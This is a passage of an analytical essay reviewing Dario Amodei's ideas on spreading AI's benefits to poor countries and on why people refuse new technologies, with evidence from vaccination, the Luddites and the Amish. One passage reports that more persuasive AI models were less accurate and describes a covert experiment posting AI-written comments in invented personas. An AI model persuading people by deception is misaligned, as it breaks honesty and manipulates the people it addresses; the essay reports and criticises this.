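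Amodei accepts that development plans must account for corruption and weak institutions. He proposes finding interventions that get around them and giving governments better advice through AI finance ministers and central bankers. He leaves open how to persuade governments to adopt these advisers while respecting their right to decide for themselves.

The East Asian record offers less support for AI advisers than Amodei suggests. Rethink Priorities cites Peter Evans' research on South Korea and Taiwan, where officials were independent enough to resist capture by business but also worked closely with it. Officials need both, because independence alone leaves them unresponsive and close ties alone make them corrupt. AI could strengthen their independence by leaving fewer decisions to officials who might take bribes. But the ties took decades of building trust, and an AI adviser has no obvious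 way to speed that up. If this account is right, good advice was a small part of what made those governments effective.

AI could also make bad governments worse. Facial recognition and automated monitoring of social media make it easier to suppress dissent. A ruler who can stay in power that way has less need to win support by providing schools and clinics. Automation would make this worse if rulers no longer needed their people's work, a worry Karthik Tadepalli shares. AI also increases demand for minerals, some of which come from badly governed countries. After Myanmar's coup in 2021, for example, rare earth mining boomed and helped finance the military regime.

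Amodei agrees with much of this. In his section on democracy, he writes that AI will probably enable much better propaganda and surveillance, and that he sees no strong reason to expect it to favor democracy. But he does not raise this concern in his section on poverty, where he treats governments mainly as institutions that need better advice, even though some of them would be buying the surveillance tools.

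In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei wondered whether everyone in an authoritarian country could have a personal AI model that protects them from surveillance. He said he did not know if it would work, and recalled that people once had similar hopes for social media.

Rethink Priorities concludes that an optimistic outcome requires geography to be the main obstacle, AI to do little harm to institutions, and the factory route to survive or be replaced. The report reviews other research and contains no model, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely this combination is. It also does not focus on superintelligence, and Amodei could reply that his powerful AI would do far more than the tools the report considers. That reply works for disease and crops but is much weaker for institutions, because more capable AI would give more help to whoever controls it, including a government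 that is robbing its people.

### Benefits in return for support

Amodei's most concrete plan for sharing AI's benefits comes from his strategy for defending democracy. In the 2024 essay, he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in AI and block its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in exchange for their support. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology.

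*Policy on the AI Exponential* develops the plan, under which members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend each other. They would use trade policy to spread AI's economic benefits within the coalition and could align their drug approvals so that new treatments reach them all sooner. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible and the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

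This is hard to reconcile with his moral claim, at the end of his section on poverty, that dignity and equality are something "we owe to every human being on earth". What we owe to every person cannot depend on the foreign policy of that person's government, especially if it is a dictatorship that nobody voted for. The plan also puts more pressure on governments when it withholds more valuable benefits, which are the ones people most need.

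*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes three reasons a country might share the benefits of AI. Two of them, faster growth in poor countries and greater independence for them in developing AI, are altruistic. The third is geopolitical, and includes gaining cooperation on AI governance or advancing a state's own interests. Amodei appeals to the altruistic reasons when he explains why sharing matters and to the geopolitical ones when he explains how it would happen. A coalition could serve both kinds of aim in a poor democracy that wants to join. These aims conflict for poor people in a country that does not join or that the coalition will not admit.

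Amodei offered a partial solution in the Patel interview. He said his concern is with authoritarian governments, not their people, and that "we need to find a way for people everywhere to benefit". He thought it would be fine to sell cures to authoritarian countries, but not chips or data centers.

Under that rule, a sick person would not have to wait for a change of government, which fits Amodei's moral claim much better. But the June essay, written four months later, does not repeat the rule and lists faster drug approval among the benefits of membership. Selling a cure helps only people who can pay, or whose government will pay for them. The rule also covers only medicine, and a country without access to chips and data centers would find it harder to build the industries that Amodei expects to produce growth.

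A better argument for conditions is that some governments would use AI against their own people. Rethink Priorities asks whether AI companies could give more access to states that make credible commitments about how they will use AI. It also worries that such deals could give suppliers unfair leverage or become a channel for bribes. Amodei's requirement that coalition members reject AI-powered repression is a condition of this kind, and it protects the people he wants to help, unlike a requirement to support the coalition's strategy.

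### Pledges and duties

In the February interview, Amodei said that with powerful AI, growth would come easily but distribution of the benefits and political freedom would not, and that policy should focus on those two. His policy essay four months later deals with developing countries in one item on a list, where he says that coordination among coalition members "could help" bring AI's benefits to those countries.

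The firmest promises involve money. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company's staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic has committed to matching those donations. He praises the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's program against AIDS, for saving tens of millions of lives in developing countries. But he discusses the pledges as a response to inequality and job losses in general. He does not reserve any of the money for poor countries, and the donors will choose where it goes.

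Amodei told Patel that Anthropic also works with philanthropists and with groups that deliver medicine in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America. He gave no budget or target for this work, and the company could stop it at any time.

AI companies' binding duties concern safety. Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to be open about how they manage the risks of their models. None of these laws requires a company to serve poor countries or charge them less. Amodei's later proposals do not require this either. Anthropic's commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) cover risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI improves itself and on the pace of development.

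Taxes could make sharing AI's gains compulsory, and Amodei supports them. He suggests that governments could tax AI companies or capital gains to fund a basic income if many people permanently lose their work. But governments spend taxes mostly on their own residents, and Rethink Priorities reports that the United States and China have over 90% of the computing capacity for frontier AI. Malawi, for example, cannot tax a data center in Virginia. Unless the countries that collect these taxes agree to send some of the money abroad, the only compulsory form of sharing Amodei proposes would mainly help people in countries that are already ahead.

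## Why people refuse a technology, and whether refusal fades

Wider access helps only people who want what AI offers. Amodei expects some to refuse it, and compares them to the anti-vaccine movement and the Luddites. He worries about a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would help them decide better. As everyone else's decisions improved, the gap would keep growing, and those who refused could become a "dystopian underclass". He adds that some researchers, whom he does not name, think this would undermine democracy. He promises to say more in his section on democracy, but does not discuss people who opt out there.

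Amodei thinks it would be wrong to force anyone to adopt a technology, so he proposes improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He also expects the problem to shrink by itself, because anti-technology movements have been "more bark than bite". He argues that individuals usually adopt health and consumer technologies in the end, while the technologies that stay blocked, such as nuclear power, tend to be ones that societies decide on collectively.

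Few reviewers of the essay took up this argument. In the most direct reply, *Some extracts from Dario Amodei’s 2024 essay, “Machines of Loving Grace”* (2025), Richard D. North suggests that a person might reasonably opt out of AI on social media, where he thinks it spreads untruths, and still opt in to its health benefits. This matters because the feedback loop requires people to refuse the particular tools that would help them decide. Someone who avoids AI-generated videos but takes an AI-designed drug is not falling behind. Most of the other evidence on Amodei's argument comes from research on technology and health that doesn't discuss his essay.

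### Who avoids AI, and why

American surveys support the claim that people complain about a technology and adopt it anyway. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Pew also found that the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in mid-2025.

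Many people who do not use AI have not refused it. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and software developers. About half had used ChatGPT by the start of 2024. Workers generally thought it could save them a lot of time, but many said that their employer restricted it or that they would need training first. Humlum and Vestergaard also told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. This changed the workers' beliefs and intentions but had little effect on whether they later used ChatGPT.

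Amodei's remedy also assumes that people who understand AI better will want it more. But Tully, Longoni and Appel's *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. People who know little about AI don't necessarily make bad decisions, so this finding does not refute the first step of the feedback loop. It does make it harder to assume that the people who refuse AI are those who understand it least.

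The next step in the argument is that AI would improve the decisions of people who now decide badly. Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving some an AI mentor over WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved by about 20%, while those who had been struggling did about 10% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. In this study, the struggling owners, who are the kind of people Amodei worries about, would have been better off opting out.

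*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of about 5,000 customer support agents, suggests the reverse. An AI assistant raised productivity by about 15% on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. Answering customers is a narrower task than running a business, and the assistant had learned from the company's best agents. The Kenyan mentor ran on GPT-4, and powerful AI should give much better advice. The feedback loop therefore becomes more plausible as AI improves, but it depends on tools that reliably help weak decision-makers, and access to a chatbot does not guarantee that help.

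### Vaccination

Amodei's comparison with the anti-vaccine movement is less reassuring than he thinks. Opposition to vaccines is more than two centuries old, and in some countries it is growing. In the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 3.6% of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one required vaccine in the 2024–25 school year, up from 2.5% five years earlier. Coverage with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine fell from 95.2% to 92.5% over the same period.

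Most parents still vaccinate, as Amodei would predict. But measles is so contagious that a community needs about 95% coverage to prevent outbreaks, so even a drop of a few percentage points can lead to them. A country has eliminated measles when the virus has not circulated there for at least a year, and it loses that status if one chain of infection continues for 12 months. Canada lost it in November 2025. In January 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Spain, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had lost it too, based on infections in 2024.

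Refusal explains only part of why children go unvaccinated. In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Vaccination in the UK* (2025) emphasizes practical obstacles, such as parents struggling to book or get to an appointment. Access matters even more in poor countries, where persuasion would do little for a family whose clinic has closed. WHO and UNICEF estimate that 14.3 million infants received no vaccines at all in 2024, and that about half of the world's unvaccinated children live in 26 countries affected by conflict or instability, though these countries have only a quarter of the world's infants.

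Where refusal does matter, it is concentrated in particular communities. Canada's outbreak spread heavily through Mennonite and other Anabaptist communities with low vaccination rates. Refusal can therefore fade in the national average while remaining normal in one town or church. The evidence best supports a version of Amodei's underclass in which members of a group refuse a technology and suffer the consequences together.

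High vaccination rates are also weaker evidence of free choice than they seem, because many governments require children to be vaccinated before they start school. After California stopped accepting exemptions based on personal belief, the share of kindergartners with all their required vaccines rose from 92.8% in 2015–16 to 95.6% a year later. Even the eradication of smallpox, Amodei's best example of spreading a health benefit to everyone, involved force. Historian Paul Greenough's *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign* (1995) describes how health workers in India and Bangladesh sometimes broke into homes and vaccinated people against their will. Amodei rules out such methods, so he cannot assume that AI-enabled medicine will match the results of campaigns that used them.

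The comparison is unfair to Amodei in one respect. A parent who refuses the measles vaccine endangers other people's children, whereas refusing an AI tutor or a cancer drug mostly hurts the person who refuses. A small minority of refusers could bring measles back, but a minority of that size would not stop everyone else from benefiting from AI.

### Changing people's minds

Information about vaccines often fails to persuade the people it is meant for. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler, Richey and colleagues showed 1,759 American parents one of four messages or an unrelated text. The messages corrected the myth that the measles vaccine causes autism, described the diseases, showed pictures of sick children, or told the story of a baby who nearly died. None made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The correction convinced some parents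 that the myth was false, but it lowered the intention to vaccinate among those who disliked vaccines most.

A conversation with an AI could work better, because the AI can answer each person's own objection. The best evidence for this is *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), in which Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Participants' belief in their theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. This supports Amodei's hope that AI can improve people's understanding, even of subjects they hold strong views on.

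Results for vaccines are less impressive. Sehgal, Rai, Tonneau and colleagues describe a trial with 930 parents in *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (2025). The parents lived in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom and were hesitant about vaccinating their children against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer. Some talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, some read official health material, and some received nothing. Compared with receiving nothing, the chatbots raised intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, but the effect faded within 15 days, while the effect of the official material was still there after 45 days.

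Both experiments measured only what people said, so they could not show whether anyone got a vaccine. Milkman, Patel, Gandhi and colleagues measured actual vaccinations in *A Megastudy of Text-Based Nudges* (2021), with more than 47,000 patients who had an upcoming doctor's appointment. Text messages raised flu vaccination by about 5% on average, or roughly two percentage points. The most effective message told patients that a flu shot was reserved for them. It contained no argument for vaccination, and probably worked on people who had no objection to the vaccine but had not got around to it.

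Amodei's remedy faces another difficulty when people refuse AI itself. Everyone in the chatbot experiments had agreed to take part, but people who distrust AI have an obvious reason not to let a chatbot explain why AI is trustworthy. The chatbot would also belong to a company that profits if it persuades them. Amodei's warning about AI companies sounding like propagandists applies at least as much to a chatbot that praises AI in millions of private conversations.

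Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving people or hiding what they would need to know to judge it. AI can easily be used this way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debate forum, some in the voices of invented people, including a trauma counselor and a rape victim. The forum's users learned of the experiment only after it had ended. If Amodei's objection to coercion rests on respect for people's choices, it also rules out manipulation.

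### Good reasons to refuse

Many of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were experts in using those machines, so they are a poor example of people who failed to understand a technology. Nottinghamshire knitters had worked on stocking frames for generations. E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes how they objected to employers who cut rates, hired untrained workers and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings, and often spared the frames of employers who paid properly. Unions were illegal, so the workers had few other ways to bargain. Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Machine Breakers* (1952), called such tactics "collective bargaining by riot".

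The movement ended because the state suppressed it, not because its members came to like the machines. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent thousands of soldiers and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The workers' fears about wages were reasonable. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

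Amodei could reply that wages later rose strongly, and that everyone alive today is better off because the Luddites lost. He could also say that a cure for malaria does not threaten the patient's job. The second reply is better because it distinguishes AI that a person uses from AI that an employer uses to replace that person. But it also means that the Luddites do not belong in his argument, because they were refusing a bad deal, and explaining the science to them would not have improved it.

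Amodei's description of refusers as the people "least able to make good decisions" has a similar problem. If refusing AI is itself the evidence of poor judgment, the argument is circular. The description is partly defensible because he offers this group only as an example, and some refusals are mistakes. A parent who rejects the measles vaccine because of the myth that it causes autism is wrong about a fact. But someone who refuses an AI companion because it would replace time with friends may have the facts right and want a different life.

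North doubts that more information would settle disagreements of this second kind. He points out that parliaments are already full of people better informed than their voters, and he describes politics as keeping "many discordant human aspirations in play". Amodei concedes some of this near the end of his essay, where he writes that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with". He also says in a footnote, which people who want to go slower could cite, that the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

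Amodei's best answer to the charge of paternalism is that he would let people refuse. He counts autonomy over one's own life among the basic human intuitions behind his vision, and he wants governments that adopt AI advisers to keep their right of self-determination. On this view, opting out can be a problem for society and still be a person's right. But respecting that right requires keeping life decent for people who opt out, which he does not discuss. A "dystopian underclass" would result partly from how everyone else treated them.

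The Amish show that refusal need not lead to misery. Their communities decide together which technologies to accept, and many allow solar panels while rejecting power from the grid. An unsigned commentary on societas.online argues that groups like the Amish will eventually make up most of humanity because they have so many children. There are about 410,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. At that pace they would take about 285 years to outnumber today's other 8 billion or so people, even if nearly all their children stayed Amish and the rest of the population didn't grow. That is too far off to matter for Amodei's timeframe of five to ten years, but a community that has grown this steadily is hard to describe as an underclass.

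### When refusing is not an individual choice

The Amish can live this way partly because they have their own farms, workshops and schools. Most people depend on employers, who can make the choice for them. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told all staff that he expected them to use AI and that it would count in their performance reviews. In surveys, an employee who then starts using AI would look like someone who had come to accept it, even if they would otherwise have lost their job. So refusal may fade, as Amodei predicts, but for reasons he would not welcome.

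Governments can apply the same pressure through public services. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) describes an experiment with an older technology in the Indian state of Jharkhand, which began to require fingerprint checks before people could collect subsidized food. The checks by themselves did not reduce corruption, and people who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less food. Many of them had probably never refused anything, but they faced the same penalty as someone who had. AI could more safely help everyone claim what their government owes them, as Amodei hopes, if people could still claim it from a human.

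Amodei is right that collective decisions block technologies more effectively than individual ones, but this undermines his optimism about poor countries. Some of the advances he is counting on require a government to decide for everyone. For example, he suggests wiping out malaria mosquitoes with gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a whole wild population, and nobody in the area could opt out. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria, a research group working toward gene drives, to stop all its activities in the country. The group had released modified mosquitoes there shortly before, though these did not carry a gene drive. The order stopped the research even for families who would have welcomed it.
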